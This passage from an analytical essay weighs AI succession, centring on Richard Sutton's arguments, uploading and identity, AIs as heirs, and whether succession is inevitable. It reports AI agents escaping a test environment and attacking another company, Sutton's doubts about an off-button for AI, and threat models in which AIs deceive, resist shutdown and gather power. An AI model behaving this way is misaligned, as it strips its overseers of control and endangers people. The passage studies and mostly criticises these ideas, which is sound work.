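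Any approval of AI succession appears on the optimistic side of the debate, in six of about a hundred arguments. Four speakers said that AI could carry life and humanity's legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died. One thought artificial beings would value the distant future more than people do. Another argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because an AI would probably kill us for some higher purpose and the universe could go on doing something interesting.

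These numbers can't be turned into a percentage of the field because Fridman chooses his guests, many of them are not AI researchers, and he doesn't ask each one whether humanity should be replaced. Some successionist reasoning is also categorized as something else. For example, an argument very similar to Schmidhuber's about curious AIs is counted as a reason for optimism about control.

Another weakness of the method is that when people leave their values unstated, the models fill them in by assuming that the speaker is making a coherent argument. In an earlier version of the paper, the models attributed to Yampolskiy the unstated premise that humanity's destruction is bad, and rated their confidence at 100. That was surely right for Yampolskiy, but it is the one premise a successionist would reject. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which is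 reassuring about the summaries in general but is weak evidence of how the models handle such a rare case.

### Why the idea might spread among people who build AI

Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, has tried to explain why it would spread even if it were. His explanation starts with a theory from neuroscience called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and adjusts its picture of the world when it is wrong. Ideas are parts of that picture. The mechanism then goes like this:

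1. Two parts of a person's picture can conflict with each other, which is uncomfortable. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance.
2. An idea that removes the conflict brings relief, so people tend to keep it and pass it on, whether or not it is true.
3. When many people have the same conflict, they all have a use for the same kind of idea.
4. People keep recombining old ideas and trying them out on one another. Most combinations go nowhere, but one that relieves a widely shared conflict is likely to catch on.
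5. People who build AI share several such conflicts, and successionism relieves all of them.

The sharpest conflict is that people speeding up a technology they know to be dangerous also want to think well of themselves. Kulveit adds that it is sad to expect machines to outdo people at everything they are proud of, and frightening to think about extinction. People also like to be on the winning side of history. They have learned from the past few centuries that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that might end it.

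An idea that settled all this would have to cast the builders as heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Kulveit thinks the ingredients already existed, including contempt for human failings, the claim that AIs deserve moral concern, and the belief that history has a direction. Together, they make the end of human control look like an achievement rather than a disaster the builders are causing. He also suspects that chatbots help spread the idea, because some talk to users about the chatbots' own consciousness or a cosmic partnership between humans and AI, and users repeat it.

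Successionism is only one way to resolve the conflict between building AI and fearing its risks, and Kulveit considers it a less common one. Engineers can also tell themselves that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, or that the risk is not very high. Both are easier to say in social settings, which may be why successionism remains rare even though the conflict is widespread.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the development of AGI, and to grow as AGI approaches. Nobody seems to have tested this by checking whether the view is more common at the leading laboratories than among, say, university researchers who work on computer vision, and whether it has become more common since 2022. His account explains why an old idea might find new believers now better than it explains where the idea came from. Moravec was cheerful about human obsolescence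 in the 1980s, when hardly any of his colleagues expected a catastrophe, and Schmidhuber made his plans as a boy, so neither man seems to have been trying to ease a guilty conscience.

The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. A man may believe that his wife is faithful because he could not bear the alternative, and he may still be right. People who fear AI may also find their belief flattering, since it lets them feel that they have grasped a terrible secret and that their work might save the world. Rejecting beliefs because they are comforting would rule out nearly all beliefs about AI.

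Kulveit answers that people are more prone to comforting beliefs on some subjects than on others. If an engineer holds a comforting but false belief about a bridge, its collapse will reveal the mistake, but no comparable event tests a belief about what makes the universe valuable. A clever person can also find a profound-sounding argument for almost any position. These are fair reasons to be suspicious of successionism. If people would adopt it whether or not it was true, its popularity is no evidence for it. But the arguments for it still have to be answered one by one, and they are no weaker because the people who make them find them comforting.

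### What Sutton's standing is worth

Many people have heard of Sutton's view mainly because of his reputation, which deserves weight on some parts of the question. He helped invent methods that other researchers use every day. "The Bitter Lesson" described a pattern that many of his colleagues had resisted, and it has held up well since. People outside the field have good reason to listen when he says that nothing in principle prevents machines from surpassing human intelligence. He has also seen how researchers behave, so his belief that they won't stop at the human level deserves some weight.

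He has less authority on the parts of the argument that fall outside machine learning. Whether power goes to the most intelligent is a question about politics and economics, and many intelligent people have worked for less intelligent ones. The mathematics of reinforcement learning also has no bearing on whether people should welcome that outcome, which is a question about value.

Hinton and Bengio have won the Turing Award, as Sutton has, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion from his, so anyone who defers to Turing Award winners needs another reason to choose between these views. Counting the eminent researchers on each side would not help much, since most of them are no better placed than Sutton to judge what would be good.

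No philosophy prize settles such questions either, but philosophers have the advantage of practice in finding gaps in arguments about value. Kulveit says that almost none of them endorse the forms of successionism he describes. That should make successionists uneasy, though it is only his impression and he cites no survey.

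## Replacement, merger or descent: are AIs our heirs?

People who endorse AI succession describe it in three ways, sometimes in the same talk: machines will replace us, we will merge with them, or they will be our descendants. Someone who accepts replacement has to believe that the future can be good without anyone like us in it. Merger is good for living people only if they can join the machines and are still themselves afterwards. Calling AIs our descendants assumes that they are related to us closely enough for their success to count as ours. An argument for one of these assumptions doesn't support the others.

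### "Digital intelligence or augmented humans"

Sutton told Patel that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". The "or" makes his claim easier to defend, but it joins two outcomes that differ enormously for anyone alive at the time, so being certain that one of them will happen is no comfort. If augmented humans take over, a forty-year-old nurse might get an implant that improves her memory and go on living with her family. If digital intelligence takes over, she may lose her job, her say in what happens and possibly her life, and whatever comes next might preserve nothing of her.

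Sutton's own reasoning suggests that augmented humans would before long lose power to machines with no biological parts. He thinks power goes to the most intelligent, and an augmented human would still do part of her thinking with neurons. She would also start life as a child, and Sutton pointed out to Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital mind could learn once and pass the results to its copies.

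He conflates the two again when he talks about freedom. In Toronto, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he called the autonomy of "enhanced" beings a moral question to address now. But a woman with an implant has rights because she had them before the operation, so her case is no evidence about the rights of a machine that was never a person.

When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, he said, "I don't think that's true at all." He expected the world to become more exciting for people. This is a hope for coexistence rather than merger, and it depends on how the machines behave.

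### Would the person who joins a machine survive?

Moravec imagined an operation in which a robot surgeon replaces a brain with a simulation, one clump at a time. He designed it to make the patient's survival look obvious, but it isn't obvious to philosophers who study personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time.

Eric Olson defends a biological account, on which each of us is a living human animal. An upload isn't an animal, so on this account a person who is uploaded dies, and the resulting program is wrong to think it is that person. Uploading the person gradually doesn't change this, because the animal still dies.

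The main rival goes back to John Locke, who tied identity to memory and consciousness. Modern versions hold that the patient survives if her memories, intentions and character carry on. An accurate upload would meet this condition, but somebody could run the program twice. Both copies would remember her childhood and have an equal claim to be her, but they can't both be her, because they are two people. It would be very odd if her survival depended on how many times the surgeon ran the program.

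Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, formulates this problem mathematically. His main examples are AI systems that engineers copy or retrain, though he means the framework to cover other lineages too. For each change to a system, he records which earlier characteristics could continue as which later ones, so a characteristic may have no descendant, one or several. If swapping two descendants would leave this record unchanged, any rule that uses only the record must give both the same status. To pick one as the true continuation, people would need something outside the record, such as a law that the first copy to wake up keeps the passport.

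Shkrob's scheme also shows how easily something can count as surviving without surviving in a way anyone would want. When two lines lead into one, he counts each as preserved, although the difference between them has disappeared. Moravec's uploads swap memories until each holds mostly other people's. They could all count as preserved in this sense, even though no distinct person would be left.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit responded to the puzzle about copies by arguing that we should care about how strongly a future mind is connected to ours through memory and character, not about identity. On this view, having two well-connected copies is about as good as ordinary survival. This is the most promising view for someone who wants to upload, but connection comes in degrees. An upload that ran a thousand times faster and kept rewriting itself might have little connection to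 the original person within a few years. On Parfit's view, uploading would then have been more like having a remarkable great-grandchild than living forever.

Gradually replacing neurons with artificial ones appeals to people who think that they are their brains. Brains already replace most of their molecules, although most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a patient's conscious experience would continue if each artificial neuron did exactly what the old one did, so that her behaviour never changed. If her experience vanished along the way, either replacing a single neuron would have ended it, or it would have faded while she sincerely insisted that everything was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible.

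That is a good argument that the end result would be conscious, but it doesn't show that the end result would be her. Thomas Hobbes raised a similar difficulty in the seventeenth century about a ship whose owners replace every plank while someone keeps the old planks and puts them back together. If the surgeon kept the patient's neurons alive and reassembled them, a woman with the original brain would wake up and claim to be the patient.

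(Gradual would also have to be rather quick. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a surgeon who wanted to finish in ten years would need to replace some 270 a second.)

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by Chalmers and David Bourget, about 54 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and 27 per cent towards the view that it is survival. That doesn't settle the question, but it makes merger a poor general reassurance. Someone who believes that uploading would kill her would see an invitation to join the machines as an invitation to be replaced. Enhancement avoids most of this problem because it keeps her living brain, but it keeps the brain's slow parts too.

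### Agüera y Arcas on symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who shared the Toronto stage with Sutton, thinks of technology in ecological terms. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life has become more complex largely through symbiosis, in which separate things come to depend on each other and may join into a larger whole. In the best-known example, championed by the biologist Lynn Margulis, one cell took in another well over a billion years ago, and the descendants of the cell inside became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy.

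Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues at Google filled a simulated soup with short strings of random code, repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program, and split it again. After millions of these encounters, programs that copied themselves appeared and spread, though nobody had written one. He takes this as evidence that cooperation between simple parts can create life-like complexity without much help from random mutation.

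He thinks people and their machines are already partners of this kind, because people in a modern city would starve without machines, and the machines would rust without people to maintain them. In his view, AI is the latest stage of a partnership that began with the first tools. Asking whether AI will succeed us therefore misdescribes it, since people are part of the larger whole.

Symbiosis describes the present well. AI companies need people to mine the metals, build the chips and keep the power on, and more and more people rely on AI for their work. It is also a more modest idea than uploading, because nobody has to survive as a program. But partners in a symbiosis can fare very differently. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, probably with well over a thousand genes. A human mitochondrion has 37 and can't live outside the cell. People could likewise become indispensable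 to a machine civilisation but have no say in where it went.

Partners can also become dispensable. Horses and people depended on each other for thousands of years. The United States had some 26 million horses and mules in about 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Agüera y Arcas's account explains why humans and AIs might do well together while each needs the other, but it doesn't show that AIs will keep needing us.

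### What makes a child an heir

The descendant framing doesn't require anyone alive today to survive, since parents die and their children carry on, but it does require a relationship between the two. Genes, upbringing, a shared culture and mutual care usually connect children to the people they succeed.

Genes matter least in deciding who counts as an heir. Adopted children are heirs in every sense that matters, and genetic ties fade quickly anyway. A descendant ten generations from now will carry on average about a thousandth of your DNA, and roughly half of your descendants at that distance will carry none. We still have a reason to care about those distant people that we don't automatically have to care about AIs, because we are connected to them through a chain of parents who will each have raised and loved the next generation. A machine could join that chain too if somebody raised it.

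The table compares four possible successors.

| Successor | Genes | Upbringing | Shared culture | Mutual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded person | Only as a record | A human childhood, remembered | Yes | Yes, at least at first |
| Enhanced human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model trained on human writing | No | Training and correction, but no childhood | A great deal, through text | Disputed |
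| Agent that learns only from its own experience | No | Only if people raise it | Only what it comes across | Only if its rewards lead to it |

An enhanced human is clearly an heir, and in most cases still one of us. An uploaded mind has nearly as strong a claim, whichever account of personal identity is right. Even if the patient died during the procedure, the upload would remember her mother's voice and want to know how her friends were, which would make it a closer heir than many children are. Uploading can therefore produce an heir even if the patient doesn't survive, though that won't console someone who expected to wake up.

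A language model inherits a lot of culture and very little else. It can recite nursery rhymes, explain a joke and write a letter of condolence because people wrote such things down. Its makers then correct it until it answers more or less as they wish, which resembles schooling. Sutton objects that children don't learn this way. He told Patel that infants wave their hands about and see what happens, and that nobody gives them examples of how to move. He may be right about infants, but a model can inherit from people without learning as infants do. Much of what adults inherit from their grandparents, such as recipes, songs and stories, also comes through imitation and words.

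Patel made a similar point with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, because there are too many steps. People had to watch their elders, copy them and make small improvements, so the knowledge accumulated over generations. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning. He thinks if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

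That concedes too much as an account of what we would pass on to a successor, though it may well be sound advice for an engineer. If the veneer contains our languages, our songs and the art of hunting seals, it contains most of what is specifically ours, and a machine with only what lies underneath would be about as closely related to squirrels as to us.

### Does Sutton's agent inherit least?

The agent that Sutton wants to build comes last in the table because it would form its own concepts instead of adopting ours. The Tech reports that in his OaK architecture, the agent sets itself problems based on features it has noticed, and each solution gives it a new way of acting and adds to its model of the world. Sutton told his audience to be proud of what an agent can do for itself while it runs. Parents feel that kind of pride in their children, but watchmakers also feel it in their watches,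 so it does not show that the agent is our descendant.

Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, gives the best reply. He told Sequoia Capital that part of the agents' experience "would be getting exposed to our culture", and that they should learn from it. Sutton also said on the programme that learning from others is extremely important. A robot that spent twenty years in a village would pick up the local language and customs, and might know them better than any chatbot. An AI that learns from experience can therefore still grow up among people. Whether it does depends on where it gets that experience, and a company in a hurry may find it more convenient to use a warehouse or the internet than a family.

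Even a good upbringing might happen only once. Sutton expects people to copy an experienced robot instead of training each new one from scratch. If one robot spent twenty years in the village and its owners made a million copies, the copies would all remember the village, but no one there would have raised or even met them. They would soon have other experiences. Sutton told Patel that copying knowledge between AIs would be "much more important than trying to learn from people". After a few rounds of copying, human culture might be a very small part of what the AIs knew.

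Care is a harder problem than culture. Babies are born with drives that nobody taught them, and they take pleasure in faces and comfort in being held. Sutton told Patel that an artificial agent's reward is "arbitrary", such as winning for a chess player or perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also reward an agent for understanding its surroundings better, but neither reward would make it fond of anyone. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how an AI might learn as brains do, has argued that human kindness depends on inborn social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write into a reward. Shapira reports in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* that Byrnes expects the next generation of AI to be less friendly than today's Claude seems to be.

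According to NUS News, Sutton said in Singapore that we should change the world AIs live in "instead of changing the AI", because those brought up where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate. He wants AIs to see cooperation as natural. A better environment would surely help, but an agent that cooperates because it benefits would have a reason to stop if the benefits ended. Even if it had always cooperated, humans would be unwise to count on it once they had little to offer in return.

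Continuing our search for understanding would not by itself make Sutton's agent our heir, though a defender of his could say that this search is a more important inheritance than customs. The agent would discover the same mathematics and physics that we did and take them further, but it would discover them because they are true. An alien physicist would know the same laws without being descended from anyone on Earth, and "colleague" would be a more accurate word for such a mind. In Toronto, Sutton asked people to celebrate AI's achievements as extensions of our civilisation's progress, but we can be proud of an achievement, such as a cathedral, without its being our heir.

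So the agent inherits least, unless its makers do a lot of work that its design doesn't require. Among the machines, language models best fit Sutton's claim that AIs are our offspring, but he considers them a dead end.

### Kinship as a choice

Sutton gets around all this by claiming that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Adoption gives this some support, since a couple who adopt a baby become its parents by choosing to.

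Adoption makes a family because the parents go on to feed the baby, sit up with it at night and teach it to talk, and in time the child comes to love them. Merely calling something a child doesn't create that bond. If AIs turned out to be cold or cruel, choosing to regard them as family would change our feelings but leave us no safer. It is also unclear who would make this choice, since a laboratory can't make it for all of humanity.

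Children normally inherit after their parents die, but AI successors would take over while humans were still alive and had children of their own. About two billion people are under fifteen. If a father gave the family house to a clever stranger and called him his son, the children he already had would have reason to complain.

Sutton also used children to argue against controlling AI, when he asked about an off-button for a child who misbehaves. "It's just assumed we want to be able to control them," he said of AIs, as Futurism reports. The question makes people recoil because the button would kill the child. Switching off an AI and keeping its memory is more like sending a child to bed, because the AI can be restarted where it stopped. Parents do send children to bed, and they also lock the medicine cabinet and keep the car keys until the child can drive. A parent who gave up every means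 of stopping a toddler would be neglectful, however much they respected the toddler's independence.

He does accept that parents have a role. In an interview with IBM, he said that we guide and teach children, who grow into independent beings and learn kindness and fairness from adults who model them. He hoped that AIs could learn values the same way, and warned that treating them as enemies might make them resist us. This picture is more attractive than a parent without a button, but it supports a long period of supervision, in which the child gains control slowly and only as it shows that it can cope.

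### Patel's objections

In the interview, Patel first asked how we should feel about future humans who were more capable than us. Sutton asked whether he meant something like the Neanderthals, who "give rise to Homo sapiens". That example seems to offer little reason for comfort or pride in being succeeded, because Neanderthals were mostly our cousins, not our ancestors. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after our ancestors had spread into their lands, and most people outside Africa get one or two per cent of their DNA from them.

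Patel then accepted the kinship for the sake of argument but denied that it would settle anything. He said that Nazis were human too, and that we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. The objection is sound, and it applies to every row of the table, because being our heir would not make an AI good. A language model could inherit our cruelty along with our nursery rhymes, since human writing contains both.

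Sutton didn't dispute this. He repeated that most people have little control anyway and that the state of the world is a reason to be open to change. Patel replied that Russians unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change they were being offered before supporting it. Sutton's answer missed the point, because someone can be open to change and still object to bad successors.

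Patel's second objection was that we could try to give AIs good values, just as parents try to give their children good values so that they behave decently if they ever become powerful. He conceded that it might be wrong to decide that your son will be president and your daughter will run Intel. Sutton asked whether there were "universal values that we can all agree on". Patel didn't think so, but said people can still teach a child to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

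Sutton conceded that we might teach general principles, suggested that change should be voluntary, and said, "That's all good." But he added that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

Human children also turn out different from their parents, but within limits. Even a very unusual teenager gets hungry, wants friends and hates being humiliated, because she has the same kind of body and brain as her grandmother. But if AIs design other AIs, as Sutton expects, each generation could alter what the next one wants. People who had brought up the first AI well would then depend on it to bring up the second.

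## Is succession inevitable?

Sutton thinks nobody can prevent AI succession, which may make it seem pointless to ask whether AIs deserve to inherit the future. His argument has four steps: no authority governs all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will go on to reach superintelligence, and the most intelligent agents will gain power. He told Patel that all four seem "clear and sure to happen".

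Several likely steps can add up to a much less likely conclusion. If each of the four had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four would hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. For the conclusion to be 99 per cent certain, each step would have to be about 99.75 per cent certain. (Succession could also come about in some other way, so it wouldn't be impossible if a step failed.)

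### No authority governs all of humanity

Sutton is right that there is no world government, but people have held back technologies without one. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and many people expected a cloned baby to follow. Dozens of countries banned attempts to clone a baby under their own laws, while the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Thirty years later, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is probably not just technical.

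Governments have also restrained valuable technologies. CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, were profitable, yet every country has joined the 1987 treaty to phase them out. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

AI is harder to restrain than any of these. Few people need a cloned baby, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, but companies and armies want more capable AI and have no substitute for it. Some governments and scientists also break restraints in secret. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme to make them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison, and the harm was limited to his own experiment. If someone secretly built a superintelligence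 that nobody could control, sending them to prison would come too late to stop the harm.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. It adds that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The Asilomar biologists went back to their experiments, so the conference is also a precedent for delay rather than prohibition.

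### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for a pause. The signatories disagreed among themselves. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that companies must therefore coordinate.

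Gao describes the same situation as Sutton but doesn't think it is hopeless. Which of them is right depends partly on what the companies would gain from each choice. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A company that races alone gets 3, and its slower rival gets nothing. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, it can expect 4*q* points from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, from racing. Slowing down is better if *q* is above two-thirds. These companies only need to trust each other, and inspectors could create that trust by confirming that both had slowed down.

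But if racing alone is worth 5 points, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Trust is no longer enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case. A national government could impose that penalty on companies within its borders, but the United States and China would have to agree to restrain each other.

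In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, and that he had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023. OpenAI had already slowed down on its own. In July, some 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused its reinforcement learning and its work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight.

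These pauses have been short. At the end of November, Amodei promised that for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic wouldn't use it for research on improving later ones. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer absurdly small. He compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who slows to 85 when they should stop.

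The governments have done less than the companies. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American security official Chris McGuire suggests that the summit's limited results may be about as much as relations between the two countries allow. The channel would help after an accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow AI development.

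The law firm Holland & Knight warns that rival companies that agree to slow down might break American antitrust law, because a court could treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output. Congress could remove this obstacle, which comes from the government having too much authority rather than too little.

The record of 2026 shows that companies will slow down for weeks after a frightening incident. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible, but it doesn't prove Sutton wrong, because it is far from showing that companies would stop for decades. Enforcement is also easier while the most capable AIs need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. If Sutton's own company, Oak Lab, built a powerful agent that learned on 20 watts, anyone could hide one in a garage, and the first step of his argument would become much harder to answer.

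### Researchers will work out how intelligence works

Brains are physical objects, and evolution produced them without understanding anything, so it would be surprising if people could never build something equally intelligent. The timing is doubtful. Controlled nuclear fusion is also possible in principle, but after more than seventy years of work no fusion power station supplies electricity.

Sutton's low opinion of language models makes the timing harder for him to judge. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that these models have none. If he is right, the systems that have impressed and alarmed people since 2022 are poor evidence that researchers are close to understanding how intelligence works. If he is wrong, language models may be on the way to superintelligence even though nobody understands how they work.

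Succession doesn't depend on this step, because a machine that nobody understood could take over as easily as one that somebody did. In their statement, the employees say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, machines might do the remaining work. That would make Sutton's forecast more likely to come true but weaken his reason for being glad about it. He wants people to be proud of having understood intelligence, and they would have little to be proud of if their machines found the answer and people couldn't follow it.

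### They will go on to superintelligence

Human-level ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that computers tend to surpass people at a task soon after matching them. Like Minsky, he thinks artificial minds could run a million times faster than ours.

Progress also tends to be uneven, so researchers might never notice a moment when AI was exactly as intelligent as a person. A system could be far better than people at mathematics and still worse at running a shop. A rule requiring companies to stop at the human level would therefore be hard to apply. It would be easier to enforce a limit on something measurable, such as the computing power that goes into a training run or the use of new models to design their successors.

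All this shows that people could go past the human level and would find it awkward to stop there, but not that they will go on. Sutton is predicting what people will choose, and people who know they are making a choice can decide differently. Competition is the main reason to expect them to continue, so this step depends heavily on the first. If the leading companies and countries found a way to restrain one another, there would be much less reason to believe that nobody would stop.

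### The most intelligent gain power

The most intelligent people often don't gain power. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and some seventy colleagues who had helped make the atomic bomb petitioned President Truman to limit its use against Japan. The army dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within weeks. Garry Kasparov was the world chess champion for fifteen years, then entered Russian politics to oppose Vladimir Putin, and now lives in exile.

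Even survival can depend more on inherited knowledge than on cleverness. Patel brought up Joseph Henrich's point that nobody could work out Arctic seal hunting alone. All 129 men on Sir John Franklin's 1845 naval expedition died after ice trapped their ships in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The sailors weren't stupid, but they lacked the skills the Inuit had learned from their elders.

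These examples are less reassuring than they look. The differences in intelligence between people are small, and a clever person still needs other people's help and has only one body. Unlike Szilard, an AI might be able to make a million copies of itself and put one in every ministry. The copies could share what they learned, so AIs wouldn't have to wait generations to build up a culture. The gap in intelligence between species is a better comparison. Hendrycks observes that tigers and gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their survival now depends entirely on us.

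Intelligence alone does not give a system power. Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control must be able to set goals, sense what is happening, decide what to do, and act with enough force to overcome obstacles. A brilliant AI on a disconnected computer could decide but could not sense or act. Somebody would have to give it bank accounts, machines and permission to use them, or leave a security gap that it could exploit.

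People also entrust decisions to others without giving up ownership. Fund managers invest trillions that belong to their clients, and the clients can take their money back. If the law never let AIs own anything, perhaps people could keep their power this way. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) cite the precedent of England's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

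So the fourth step is plausible but not inevitable. Power will go to AIs if people keep handing it to them or fail to stop them from taking it. Companies make AIs more useful by giving them access to more things, so this could well happen unless somebody works to prevent it.

### How "in the end" differs from "soon"

Even if all four steps are right, they set no date. Suppose that AI succession has the same chance, *p*, of happening in any year in which it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens within *n* years is

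1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all *n* years without it. The table gives the results for yearly chances of 5 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Yearly chance | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 99.3% |

Whether the chance of succession is 5 per cent or 1 per cent a year, it is almost certain to happen eventually, so Sutton could call it inevitable at either rate. But the rate matters a great deal to people alive now. At 5 per cent, succession is more likely than not within fourteen years. At 1 per cent, it takes 69 years to reach even odds, and most of today's adults will have died by then.

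The calculation also depends on the yearly chance staying the same. If it started at 5 per cent and halved every year, because people got steadily better at preventing succession, the chance of succession ever happening would be just under 10 per cent. Succession is inevitable only if the yearly chance stays high enough, and Sutton's four steps don't show that it must. He could reply that the yearly chance is more likely to rise, because knowledge accumulates and computers get cheaper. That may be true if nobody intervenes.

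A delay can be useful even if it prevents nothing by itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and that auditors check the figures. The companies would then move most of the computing power they use to make AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

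### Two papers that accept much of the mechanism

Hendrycks and Kulveit both describe ways AIs could gain power without a sudden revolt. They agree with Sutton that competition pushes in this direction, but they regard the result as a catastrophe.

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals have to differ, later ones have to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds have to spread faster than others. AIs are likely to meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever are most successful.

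Hendrycks then compares an AI told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law" to show which systems will spread. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money. If such AIs are only 1 per cent of the total, but companies copy them 20 per cent faster in each generation, they will be in the majority after 26 generations without anyone having planned it, and a generation of software can be very short. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour AIs that deceive people, resist being switched off and gather power. He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI to spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions.

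Selection can also favor good behavior. People bred wolves into friendlier dogs by choosing which animals had puppies, and customers and regulators could likewise choose AIs that behave well. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI to spread, but points out that seeming useful does too, and a buyer may not be able to tell the difference. He also says that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection by reducing competition. His paper is therefore a warning about what unchecked competition will do, and much of it covers ways to prevent this.

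He names Schmidhuber, Sutton and Page as people whose views alarm him, and thinks many people with such views confuse evolution with progress. He adds that the AIs themselves could suffer. Evolution produces arms races, in which each side puts more and more resources into claws or armour and neither ends up better off. If AIs evolved in the same way, they might live in perpetual conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with institutions than with the character of the AIs. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AIs did nearly all the work, these reasons to serve people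 would disappear, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Moravec's proposed remedy was to tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make a state less responsive to its citizens, because they would depend on it for income while it would not need their taxes. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive for the same reason.

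In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have less and less influence. In the worse version, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. But they believe "it is currently possible to intervene", and suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, restricting what AIs may own, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

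*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to doubt, because a society might struggle to keep building better chips if its customers had no money and its government had stopped working. Such a crisis might give people a chance to change course, but it would also cause misery.

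### Whether inevitability is a reason to welcome it

Hendrycks and Kulveit show that a person can accept much of Sutton's forecast and still dread the outcome. The two positions are consistent because Sutton's reasons for expecting succession are separate from his reasons for welcoming it.

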